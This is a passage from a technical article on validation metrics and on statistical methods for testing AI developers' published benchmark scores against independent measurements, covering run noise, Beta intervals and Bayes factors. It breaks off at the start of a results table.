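If the errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent, the joint density $\rho(\hat z,z\mid M,D)$ splits into $\rho(\hat z\mid M,D)\,\rho(z\mid D)$.

In the earlier damping example, the simulation predicted 0.20 ± 0.02 and the instrument read 0.23. With a tolerance of 0.025, the two agree if the predicted value lies between 0.205 and 0.255. 40% of the bell curve's probability is in that range, so the probability of agreement is 40%.

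For harder problems, a computer can draw thousands of pairs at random from the two distributions and count how many satisfy the rule. Complicated rules are easy to handle this way because the programmer only has to write them as "if" statements joined by "and" and "or". Vanslette and colleagues warn that a long chain of "ands" is very strict. If a simulation has a 95% chance of agreeing with each of 35 independent readings, it has only a 17% chance of agreeing with all of them. A rule that requires, for example, 90% of the readings to agree avoids this problem.

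### Familiar methods as special cases

Different inputs turn the formula into different methods.

| Method | Values compared | Agreement rule | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability metric | predicted mean and measured mean | difference below $\epsilon$ | a probability |
| Improved reliability metric | each prediction and its reading | every difference below $\epsilon$ | a probability |
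| Area metric | predicted and measured cumulative distributions | area between the curves small enough, by a threshold the user adds | 0 or 1 |
| Classical hypothesis test | a test statistic, assuming the model is right | statistic inside the $1-\alpha$ confidence interval | always $1-\alpha$ |
| Bayesian model test | each prediction and its reading | every pair exactly equal | the marginal likelihood, multiplied by a vanishingly small width |

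*Adapted from Vanslette and colleagues.*

The table shows connections between some of the metrics. The frequentist validation metric, which is not in the table, gives a confidence interval for the difference between a predicted mean and a measured mean. Adding a tolerance turns it into the reliability metric. The improved reliability metric and the Bayesian model test also differ only in their tolerance, which is zero for the Bayesian test.

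Other rows fit less well. The area metric normally gives a distance between two distributions, and Ling and Mahadevan complain that this distance has no direct interpretation. The formula turns the distance into a pass or a fail only after the user chooses a threshold, and the same step would turn any measure of distance into a "special case". Vanslette and colleagues can get a probability between 0 and 1 by treating the distributions as uncertain, though they acknowledge that the calculation may be very demanding.

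The classical test fits the metric worst. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.05, the formula gives 95% for every model and every data set, because the test is based on the assumption that the model is right. That figure is neither the p-value nor the test's result. Vanslette and colleagues concede that the test is "a bit out of place" in the table and offer a replacement that requires the model's statistic to fall inside the data's confidence interval and the data's statistic to fall inside the model's.

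If the two distributions are identical bell curves and the intervals cover 95%, the replacement gives a probability of agreement of 90%. A model with half or twice the spread of the data gets 67%, so the replacement penalizes both overconfidence and vagueness. But a model with the right spread whose centre is off by one standard deviation still gets 69%. Vanslette and colleagues accept that the replacement separates good models from bad ones rather weakly. They also argue that it removes false alarms and missed faults because it never assumes that the model is right. It removes those errors only as the classical test defines them. An engineer who uses noisy data to accept or reject a simulation can still make the wrong decision.

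### Exact agreement

For a continuous quantity, the probability of exact agreement is zero. A predicted coefficient has no chance of matching a reading to infinitely many decimal places. Vanslette and colleagues deal with this by starting with a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and shrinking it. The prediction then has to fall in a window of width $2\epsilon$ around the measured value, and the probability of that is roughly the height of the predicted curve times the width of the window:

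$$p(A\mid M,D,\epsilon)\approx 2\epsilon\int \rho(\hat z=z\mid M)\,\rho(z\mid D)\,dz.$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the whole expression does too, but the integral does not. The integral is the marginal likelihood, which is also the numerator of the equality Bayes factor. When the expression for one model is divided by the expression for another, the factor $2\epsilon$ cancels.

This happens in the damping example when the rival model is the vague one that makes every coefficient from 0 to 1 equally likely and the reading is still 0.23.

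| Tolerance | Agreement with the simulation | Agreement with the vague rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 0.025 | 40% | 5% | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 13.6% | 2% | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13% | 0.02% | 6.5 |

As the tolerance shrinks to zero, both probabilities approach zero, but their ratio approaches 6.5, which is the equality Bayes factor for this reading. With a tolerance of 0.8, everything passes and the ratio is 1, so the engineer learns nothing from the comparison.

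Benchmark scores are not quite continuous, because a model answers a whole number of questions correctly. If a model's true score is 84% and two groups test it on separate sets of 198 questions, they have about a 5% chance of finding the same number of correct answers.

### Ratios under other rules

Nothing in the ratio requires exact agreement. For any rule $B$, Vanslette and colleagues define

$$R(B)=\frac{p(A\mid M_1,D,B)}{p(A\mid M_2,D,B)}\times\frac{p(M_1\mid D,B)}{p(M_2\mid D,B)}.$$

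The first fraction, called the BVM factor, is how many times more probable agreement is for one model than for the other. It replaces the Bayes factor. The second fraction is the prior odds.

The paper demonstrates the ratio on two approximations to the curve $\cos x$, at 50 points between 0 and $\pi$. The shorter approximation is $1-x^2/2+x^4/24$, and the longer one also subtracts $x^6/720$. The agreement rule imitates how an engineer would judge a plot by eye. Most of the points, at least $\gamma$ per cent, must lie within $\epsilon$ of the true curve, and none may be more than $5\epsilon$ away.

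With fixed coefficients, each approximation either satisfies the rule or doesn't, so for a single choice of $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ the ratio can only be 0, 1, infinite or undefined. Vanslette and colleagues therefore average over many choices, with $\gamma$ from 75% to 100% and $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. The shorter approximation passes in 1,108 cases and the longer one in 2,364, so the averaged ratio is 0.47, or about 2 to 1 in favour of the longer one.

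Making the coefficients uncertain raises the averaged ratio to 0.75. The added uncertainty can move either curve by 0.7 or more at the far end, which hides much of the difference between the two curves.

These averages depend on the range of tolerances. The shorter approximation is off by 1.12 at $x=\pi$, so it breaks the $5\epsilon$ limit whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.22. If the range had stopped at 0.2, the shorter approximation would never have passed, and the first ratio would have been zero instead of 0.47. If the range had gone up to 2, the ratio would have been about 0.74. The longer approximation is more accurate in every case, but its apparent advantage depends on the range chosen. The equality Bayes factor had the same problem with the range of its alternative.

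### How much the formula unifies

Liu, Chen, Arendt and Huang drew up six criteria for a good validation metric in a 2011 review, *Toward a better understanding of model validation metrics*, and found that no existing metric met them all. According to Vanslette and colleagues, the criteria include these requirements:

- The metric should be quantitative and give every analyst the same assessment, whatever their preferences.
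- The threshold for accepting a model should not be part of the metric.
- Without uncertainty, the metric should reduce to an ordinary comparison of two numbers.
- Artificially widening the uncertainty should not make a model more likely to pass.
- The metric should work across a whole range of conditions as well as at a single one.

Vanslette and colleagues argue that their metric is the first to meet all six criteria. The formula handles many conditions at once and reduces to a plain comparison when nothing is uncertain. Their argument about the acceptance threshold is weaker. They correctly point out that the distribution of the comparison function $f$ doesn't depend on the threshold, but the probability of agreement does.

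That dependence also makes it hard to guarantee that all analysts reach the same assessment. In another example, they generate data from a wavy curve with random scatter and measurement error. One model has exactly the right curve but includes no uncertainty. If agreement requires only an average error below 0.46, this model agrees with the data with probability 0.99. When they also require 91% to 99% of the data to lie inside the model's 95% interval, the probability falls to zero because the interval has no width. A second model, with the same curve but uncertain coefficients, has a 0.93 probability of meeting both requirements, although they had to raise the limit on the average error to about 0.9.

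Each rule suits a different purpose. A designer who needs only the typical behaviour might prefer the first, while someone estimating how often a part will fail needs the scatter as well. Tohme (2020) says in the master's thesis *The Bayesian Validation Metric* that no single comparison function will suit every purpose. The formula therefore can't determine which of two analysts has the better rule, but it gives them a common notation in which to see why they disagree. Vanslette and colleagues ask users to make the rule at least as strict as the purpose requires and to state it next to every result, where readers can see if an engineer has chosen a lenient one.

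### Agreement and truth

Despite the metric's name, the basic formula doesn't use Bayes' rule. It doesn't require a prior probability for the prediction, and the result is not the probability that the prediction is right.

Suppose an AI model's true score on a benchmark is 84%, and two groups measure it without bias, each using its own sample of 198 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The two scores will fall within 1 point of each other only about 21% of the time. Even if both groups report exactly 84% and neither has made a mistake, the formula gives a 21% probability of agreement within 1 point, because each true score could differ from the reported one. To raise that probability to 95%, each group would need more than 10,000 questions.

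The calculation assumes independent errors. If both groups use the same 198 questions, the user needs the joint density $\rho(\hat z,z\mid M,D)$ instead of the product of the two separate densities. Using the product would make two consistent scores look less consistent than they are.

A low probability of agreement can also accompany evidence in favour of agreement. With the reading of 0.23 and a tolerance of 0.025, the damping simulation's probability of agreement was 40%, yet the interval test gave a Bayes factor of 12.6 in favour of agreement within that tolerance. The two figures are consistent because, under a uniform prior from 0 to 1, the true coefficient had only a 5% chance of lying within the tolerance before the reading. The reading raised that chance to 40%, which increased the odds from 1:19 to about 2:3, a factor of 12.6. An engineer who had started at even odds would end at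 93%. The 40% therefore depends on having had no particular reason to expect the simulation to be nearly right, and few engineers would test a simulation if that were the case.

### Widening the uncertainty

As with the equality Bayes factor, stating a larger uncertainty lowers the probability of agreement when the prediction matches the measurement, but can raise it when the prediction misses. The table below gives this probability, at a tolerance of 0.025, for the damping simulation, which predicts 0.20.

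| Stated standard deviation | Agreement if the reading is 0.20 | Agreement if the reading is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 17% |

Someone who already knows that the reading is 0.25 could more than double the probability of agreement by changing the stated standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.05. Similarly, suppose an AI developer claims a score of 90% and an outsider measures 84% with a standard error of 2.6 points. The probability of agreement within 1 point is about 2% if the developer states no uncertainty, and about 8% if the developer states a standard error of 6 points.

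Liu and colleagues found this flaw in every metric they reviewed except the frequentist one. Vanslette and colleagues reply that the frequentist metric has it too once the user adds a tolerance. They argue that adding uncertainty just to pass a test is "indistinguishable from scientific misconduct". If there are good reasons for adding it, they say, the model has changed and a different result is appropriate. They therefore assume that users are honest.

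That reply is reasonable for a team checking its own simulation, but it concedes that the metric meets the criterion only when nobody exploits it, which means the metric does not really meet it. It is also harder to assume nobody will exploit the metric when a company is defending a published claim, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a wide error bar reflects real uncertainty. The stricter rule in the wavy-curve example offers some protection, because it fails a model for being too vague if more than 99% of the data fall inside the model's 95% interval. But this check needs many readings, and a single benchmark score provides only one.

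The metric can also reward the opposite fault. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a method of scoring forecasts "proper" if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. The "probability score", which adds up the probability that a forecast gave to values near the observed one, is not proper. The probability of agreement within a tolerance equals this score when the instrument is very accurate.

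In the damping example, suppose the modeller believes that the coefficient is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over the readings they expect, the probability of agreement will average 62% if they state that uncertainty and 79% if they state 0.20 with no uncertainty. The modeller can therefore expect a better result by understating their uncertainty before the test, though after a bad reading they would improve the result by claiming more uncertainty.

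Exact agreement has an advantage here. The logarithm of the predicted density at the observed value is a proper score, and as the tolerance shrinks, the logarithm of the probability of agreement becomes that score plus a constant. Adding the logarithms is the usual way to combine independent tests, so a modeller who has to state a distribution in advance does best, on average, by stating the one they believe. But this score doesn't stop anyone from widening the distribution after seeing the measurement.

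The logarithmic score gives no credit for putting probability close to the observed value, which is often what an engineer cares about. For such cases, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score, which is proper and does give credit for closeness. When the forecast is a single number, this score equals the absolute error.

### Fitting models by agreement

Later work has used the metric mainly to fit models. In *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Model Calibration*, Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi (2019) replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the probability of agreement, so that parameter values become more plausible the more often they satisfy the user's rule for agreement. They do this to handle data that ordinary Bayesian fitting cannot. If the readings have no stated error, or errors with a hard limit, there may be no curve of the chosen form that is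 consistent with all of them, and ordinary fitting then gives every parameter value a probability of zero.

In one example, Tohme and colleagues fit a curve with two adjustable parameters to seven measurements of how fast bacteria grow at different concentrations of food. The growth rates run from 0.053 to 0.125 per hour. They treat the readings as exact and accept any curve that comes within 0.03 of all seven. To set a tolerance, they start with a very small one and increase it until their search begins to find acceptable curves.

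They acknowledge that a large enough tolerance will always produce a model that fits. In this example, a tolerance of 0.036, which is not much larger, would also let a flat line at 0.089 pass, which would mean that bacteria grow equally fast however much food they have. A tolerance chosen this way also reflects how badly the model fits rather than how much error the user can accept. The more usual remedy is to give the readings a realistic measurement error, after which ordinary Bayesian fitting works.

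Tohme and colleagues also note an overlap with Approximate Bayesian Computation, which is used when a model's likelihood is too hard to calculate. It simulates data from many parameter values and keeps the values whose output falls within a set tolerance of the real data. The arithmetic can be the same, but its users regard the tolerance as a source of error and want it as small as is practical, whereas the Bayesian Validation Metric makes the tolerance part of the definition of agreement.

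*Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses the metric to train neural networks to maximize their agreement with the data. When the rule demands exact agreement, this is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood, a standard training method that the earlier Deep Ensembles technique essentially used. Training with the metric differs from this only when the user picks another rule.

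## Writing a developer's claim as a testable prediction

Every method described so far needs a probability distribution for the measurement. To build one for the claim "our model scores 86%", a tester must work out exactly what the developer is claiming and then estimate how much the score would vary if someone repeated the test honestly.

### What the claim covers

Two groups can both run GPQA Diamond but test the model differently. Epoch AI looked at four popular sets of testing code and found that each used a different prompt. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, also ranged from 0 to 1 across the four.

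The score also depends on the service that hosts the model. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies, some of the companies cut answers short or returned errors. Epoch AI counted the errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which lowered the scores for those hosts. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

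Before testing a claim, the tester therefore needs to know, or assume:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting and the service that ran it;
- the questions, including any that the developer left out;
- the prompt, tools, agent software, temperature and limit on answer length;
- the number of attempts at each question, and whether the score uses their average, the best one or the most common answer;
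- the grader, and how it treats missing answers;
- the weights, if the score combines several benchmarks;
- whether the claim is "equal to 86%" or "at least 86%".

Omitting even a few questions can affect a score. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that scored 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500.

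The weights can matter much more. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A developer could report the overall score as about 78%, by averaging over all the questions, or as about 66%, by giving the two subjects equal weight, as the HiBayES model does. The first figure is higher because most of the questions are reasoning questions.

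A grader's mistakes can be hard to notice when the developer and the tester use the same grader. If an AI grader accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, a model that really gets 83.3% right will score 85% in both tests, so the results will agree even though both are inflated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on an AI grader's raw marks, which it describes as common practice.

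*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders when comparing results. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may lead another to score below its ability. A developer who says "our model scores 86%" may therefore mean that one particular set-up produces 86%, or that the model can reach 86% with a good set-up. A tester who gets 80% with a different prompt has evidence against the second claim only if they made a serious effort to find a good prompt.

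"At least 86%" is harder to test than "equal to 86%" because the tester has to specify how far above 86% the true score might be. Without that, the tester can't calculate how probable a measured 93% is under "at least", although 93% counts against only the "equal to" claim. The rest of this section uses "equal to", which is the natural reading of a published score.

### Run noise and question-sampling error

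Even if the tester matches every item on the list, repeating the test will usually give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how evaluators can use standard statistics to measure this variation. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* summarizes the paper's recommendations, which include generating several answers to each question and comparing models question by question. Wang (2025) measured the different kinds of noise across many models and benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

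Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly on any one attempt, and let $\bar p$ be the average over a large pool of possible questions. If a benchmark contains $n$ questions drawn at random from that pool and the model answers each once, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n}.$$

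The left side is the binomial variance, the same as for $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\bar p$. The term with $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ is the question-sampling error, which arises because questions vary in difficulty and the benchmark may contain too many easy or hard ones. The term with $\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is the run noise, which comes from the model not always giving the same answer to the same question.

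For 198 questions and an accuracy of 85%, the binomial standard error is 2.5 points. The score alone is not enough to determine how much of this error is run noise. Suppose a model always gets 150 questions right and 12 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 36. Its average score is 168 out of 198, or 84.8%. Only the 36 uncertain questions produce run noise, and each adds 1/4 to the variance of the number of correct answers. The total variance is therefore 9, which gives a standard deviation of 3 questions, or 1.5 points. The remaining 2.0 points come from question sampling, since $1.5^2+2.0^2=2.5^2$.

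This split is invented but plausible. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, imply that run noise makes up roughly half the variance for a model that solves half the problems, compared with about a third in the example.

The split between run noise and question-sampling error can differ even between tests with the same average score. Keller and colleagues found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of problems about simple data tables and a set about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given table question than on any given validity question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. The table problems therefore had less run noise and more question-sampling error.

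A tester can estimate run noise by running the benchmark twice and counting the questions whose results change between right and wrong. Each result changes with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half the count estimates the variance of the number of correct answers. In the example, about 18 results would change, which gives the correct variance of 9. Wang warns that estimating run noise only from the total scores of several runs can be quite inaccurate.

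Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove run noise. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites research that found variation between runs even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

### These questions or questions like them

Which of these errors to use depends on whether the claim is about accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, or accuracy on similar questions, which they call generalized accuracy. After one run of the example model, the error on its benchmark accuracy is 1.5 points, all from run noise. The error on its generalized accuracy is 2.5 points because it also includes question-sampling error.

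Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the marks by $\sqrt n$. Keller and colleagues show that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes error bars on benchmark accuracy too wide. They compare 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and note that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

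Repeated runs reduce the error on benchmark accuracy much more than the error on generalized accuracy. For the example model, averaging 16 runs would reduce the first from 1.5 points to 0.4, but the second only from 2.5 to 2.1. Reducing the second error further requires more questions or stronger assumptions. Keller and colleagues get narrower error bars with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together.

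Wang argues that most benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability, so evaluators should usually include question-sampling error. Wu and colleagues treat the benchmark as a fixed set of questions, partly because its makers often include unusual or deliberately difficult cases that don't represent any wider population. The fixed set is usually the right choice for checking a published score, because the developer reported a result on 198 particular questions and the tester is checking that result. Someone deciding whether the model is good at science needs generalized accuracy instead.

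### The gap between developer and tester

If the developer and the tester use the same questions and the same test set-up, every $p_i$ is the same for both. Question-sampling error therefore cancels from the difference, leaving only run noise. If the developer averages $k_D$ runs and the tester averages $k_T$, the variance of the gap between their scores is

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\left(\frac{1}{k_D}+\frac{1}{k_T}\right).$$

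If each uses a separate sample of questions from the same pool, the question-sampling variance is included twice, once for each sample. The table applies these formulas to the example model.

| Questions | Runs by developer and tester | Standard deviation of the gap | 95% range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 198 | 1 and 1 | 2.1 points | ±4.2 |
| Same 198 | 1 and 16 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| Same 198 | 16 and 16 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |
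| Tester uses a random 100 of the 198 | 1 and 1 | 3.3 | ±6.5 |
| Separate sets of 198 | 1 and 1 | 3.6 | ±7.1 |
| Separate sets of 198 | 16 and 16 | 2.9 | ±5.8 |

Suppose the developer claims 85% from one run and the tester gets 79% from one run on the same questions. A shortfall that large should occur by chance about once in 390 comparisons. A tester who treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would expect it about once in 21 and might dismiss it as noise. If the tester instead wrote 198 new questions of similar difficulty, a 6-point shortfall would be fairly ordinary, and leaving out question-sampling error would unfairly make it look like strong evidence against the developer's claim.

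Wang's measurements provide a rough check on the figure of 2.1 points. They cover more than 100,000 pairs of different models, with each model answering the same questions once. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to the binomial standard error of a single score, which is 2.5 points for a score of 85% on 198 questions. The figure of 2.1 points is lower, as expected, because two runs of one model should differ less than runs of two different models.

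A tester who doesn't know the run noise can still put an upper limit on it, because it can't exceed the binomial error. For one run each on the same questions, the standard deviation of the gap is therefore between 0 and 3.6 points. That range is too wide for a firm conclusion about a 6-point gap, which is a good reason to do a second run.

If running the whole benchmark is too expensive, the tester can choose the most informative questions instead of a random 100. Wu and colleagues use older models' results to choose the questions, and match the precision of random selection with as few as a fifth of the questions. Their method treats the new model's result on each question as fixed, so its error bars don't include variation between repeated runs.

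### When the bell curve fails

The table's 95% ranges assume that errors follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when there are many independent results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested that assumption with 80,000 simulated sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable with fewer questions.

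The failure is clearest when a model gets every question right. The estimated standard error is then zero, so a model that answers all 15 questions in a mathematics competition gets an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using a Beta distribution, which describes an unknown probability between 0 and 1. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, $s$ correct answers out of $n$ give the posterior distribution

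$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+n-s).$$

For 15 correct answers out of 15, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 99.8%. The same distribution predicts what a tester should see on new questions. The probability of $t$ correct answers out of $m$ is

$$P(t\mid s)=\binom{m}{t}\frac{\mathrm B(1+s+t,\;1+n-s+m-t)}{\mathrm B(1+s,\;1+n-s)},$$

where $\mathrm B$ is the beta function. If the tester asks 15 new questions from the same pool, the probability of another perfect score is only 52%. The probability of 14 correct answers is 26%, and of 13 or fewer, 23%. The bell-curve formula would predict a perfect score with certainty, so a single wrong answer would seem to disprove the claim.

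With 168 correct answers to 198 questions, the choice of method hardly matters. The bell curve gives an interval from 79.9% to 89.8%, and the Beta distribution gives 79.2% to 89.2%. Bowyer and colleagues don't set a number of questions above which the bell curve is safe, because that depends on the data. They recommend the Beta method for benchmarks of any size, since it is just as easy to use and performs no worse on large ones.

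### Related questions

The binomial formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about the same passage, and one misreading may lead to wrong answers on all of them. Suppose 198 questions come in groups of three, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then $1+2\times0.3=1.6$ times the binomial value. The benchmark is only as informative as 124 independent questions, and its standard error is 3.2 points instead of 2.5.

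Miller suggested clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation within each group. Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors were still unreliable on small benchmarks. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every size. That model matched the process that generated the simulated data, so it may perform less well on real benchmarks.

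Related questions can be harder to spot when a benchmark has no labelled groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a language model to measure how similar questions are in meaning, then group the similar ones. They treat the number of groups as unknown and assume the AI model has the same chance of success on every question in a group. On four sets of security tests, they found that treating every question as independent overstated the number of independent questions by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. A factor of 5.6 would make a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

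The correction can also change the score, because it gives each group of questions equal weight regardless of its size. On one set of tests, it changed the average for one small, older model from 31% to 26% and for another from 21% to 24%. A tester who corrected only their own result would be comparing it with a developer's score that measured something else.

The correlations between questions mostly affect question-sampling error. They do not widen the expected gap if the developer and the tester use the same questions and the model answers each question separately.

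### Modelling repeated answers

A tester who runs the benchmark several times can estimate every $p_i$. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give each question its own Beta distribution. If the model answers question $i$ correctly in $r_i$ of $N$ runs, the estimated accuracy $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1+r_i}{N+2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(1+r_i)(1+N-r_i)}{(N+2)^2(N+3)}.$$

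The variance covers only variation between repeated runs, which is what a comparison on shared questions needs. For tests with more than two possible marks, such as correct, partly correct, refused and badly formatted, Hariri and colleagues replace the Beta distribution with its generalization, the Dirichlet distribution. Keeping these categories separate helps a tester notice when a low score is due to cut-off answers rather than wrong ones.

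Hariri and colleagues propose their method as a replacement for Pass@k, a common score that counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The example model would score 84.8% on Pass@1 and 92.8% on Pass@4, so a developer who leaves out $k$ has not made a testable claim. Pass@k also gives unstable rankings. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, up to 80 times each, and measured how many runs it took for the ranking to reach its final order and stay there. On two of the sets, their method needed 44 and 27 runs on average, while Pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On the other two, the Pass@k ranking often failed to settle within 80 runs.

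These results concern rankings, and the formula for $\mu$ can mislead a tester who wants to check a particular score. It is based on the assumption that every value of $p_i$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, which pulls each estimate towards 50%. For an average score of 84.8%, $\mu$ is only 61.6% after one run and 81.0% after 16. The pull doesn't affect rankings, because it preserves the order of the models' average scores. But a tester who compared 61.6% with a claimed 85% would find a disagreement caused by the formula. They should convert $\mu$ back to the ordinary average, or use a prior under which most questions are likely to be answered nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

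Repeating every question equally often can also waste money. In the example, the result never changes on 162 of the 198 questions, so all the run noise comes from the other 36. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) updated the Beta distributions after every answer, then chose the question whose next answer should reduce the uncertainty most. They used this method to estimate how many questions a model passes with more than a chosen probability. On two small agent benchmarks, with 15 and 27 tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than equal repetition. It offered little advantage on a test of harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

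### Hierarchical models and differences in set-up

Separate accuracy estimates for each question or subject become unreliable when each has few results. A hierarchical model assumes that the separate accuracies come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the data. The model moves estimates based on few results towards the overall average and barely changes those based on many. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this approach for expensive agent tests, where a tester may have fewer than 20 results per task.

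Their Claude 3.5 Sonnet example has too many questions to show much benefit from the hierarchical model. Its 95% interval for coding, 44% to 49%, is almost the same as the one from the ordinary binomial formula. A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, provides better evidence. It found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. When estimating the effect of extra reasoning, they were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than resampling whole groups of results.

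Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models' performance as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A tester should not use this rule to check a developer's claim. Suppose a developer reports 168 correct answers out of 198, with an interval from about 79% to 89%. If a tester asks only ten questions and the model answers eight correctly, the tester's interval runs from roughly 50% to 95%, which contains the developer's. The two results would count as equivalent, although ten questions could hardly distinguish 85% accuracy from 65%. Like a p-value above 0.05, equivalence under this rule may only mean that the tester collected too little data.

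Hierarchical models are more useful when the test set-up is unknown. If the developer didn't publish the prompt, the tester can run several reasonable prompts and estimate how much the score varies among them. Unlike run noise, a 2-point drop caused by a prompt's wording won't average out over more questions or repeated runs, because the same prompt usually applies to every question. Epoch AI's trial of different prompts on GPQA Diamond can't provide an estimate of this variation, because run noise could account for the whole spread in scores.

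If $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$ is the standard deviation of the gap that differences in set-up would cause, and the developer claims a score of $c$, the prediction for a tester who uses the same questions is approximately

$$y_T\sim\text{Normal}\!\left(c,\;\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\left(\frac{1}{k_D}+\frac{1}{k_T}\right)+\sigma_{\text{setup}}^2\right).$$

If the developer and the tester each run the benchmark once, with the example's run noise and an assumed $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$ of 2 points, "our model scores 86%" becomes a prediction that the tester's score will follow a bell curve centred on 86% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The score should then fall between about 80% and 92% in 95% of comparisons. If each side averaged 16 runs, the standard deviation would still be 2.1 points. Almost all of that would come from differences in set-up, so publishing the prompt would do more to make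 the claim testable than running the benchmark more often. The tester should choose $\sigma_{\text{setup}}$ before seeing the new score, because choosing a larger value afterwards could make a failed claim appear to pass.

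## Computing a Bayes factor for reported benchmark scores

Once a tester has written a developer's claim as a bell curve, they need only an alternative hypothesis to compute a Bayes factor. Epoch AI's comparison of eight claimed GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements is a good test case because it includes a standard error for every measurement. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the best scored about 87%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

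### Epoch AI's eight z-tests

Epoch AI chose each developer's best-performing model that it had also tested itself. It took most of the claims from the developers' papers, blog posts and documentation. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, which divides the gap between the claimed score $c$ and the measured score $y$ by the standard error $s$ of the measurement:

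$$z=\frac{c-y}{s}.$$

For GPT-5, the gap of 1.2 points and the standard error of 2.2 give a $z$ of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.59. None of the eight p-values is below 0.05, but that doesn't show how strongly the data support the claims.

### A bell-curve alternative

Let $\theta$ be the model's true score, the average that Epoch AI's test would give without noise. The claim is that $\theta=c$. For the alternative, suppose $\theta$ follows a normal distribution centred on $c$ with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points. A wrong claim would then be off by 4 points on average, and by less than 10 points about 95% of the time. Other choices would change the results, but this one gives a plausible size for an error in a benchmark score.

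If the claim is right, the measured score differs from it only because of noise, so $y$ follows a bell curve around $c$ with variance $s^2$. Under the alternative, the error in the claim adds its own variance, for a total of $s^2+\tau^2$. The Bayes factor is the height of the narrower curve at $y$ divided by the height of the wider one:

$$B=\sqrt{\frac{s^2+\tau^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\left[-\frac{(y-c)^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2}-\frac{1}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)\right].$$

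For GPT-5, $s^2$ is 4.84 and $s^2+\tau^2$ is 29.84. The square-root term is 2.48 and the exponential term is 0.88. Their product gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of the claim.

| Model | Claimed | Measured | Standard error | p-value | Bayes factor | Bayes factor for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
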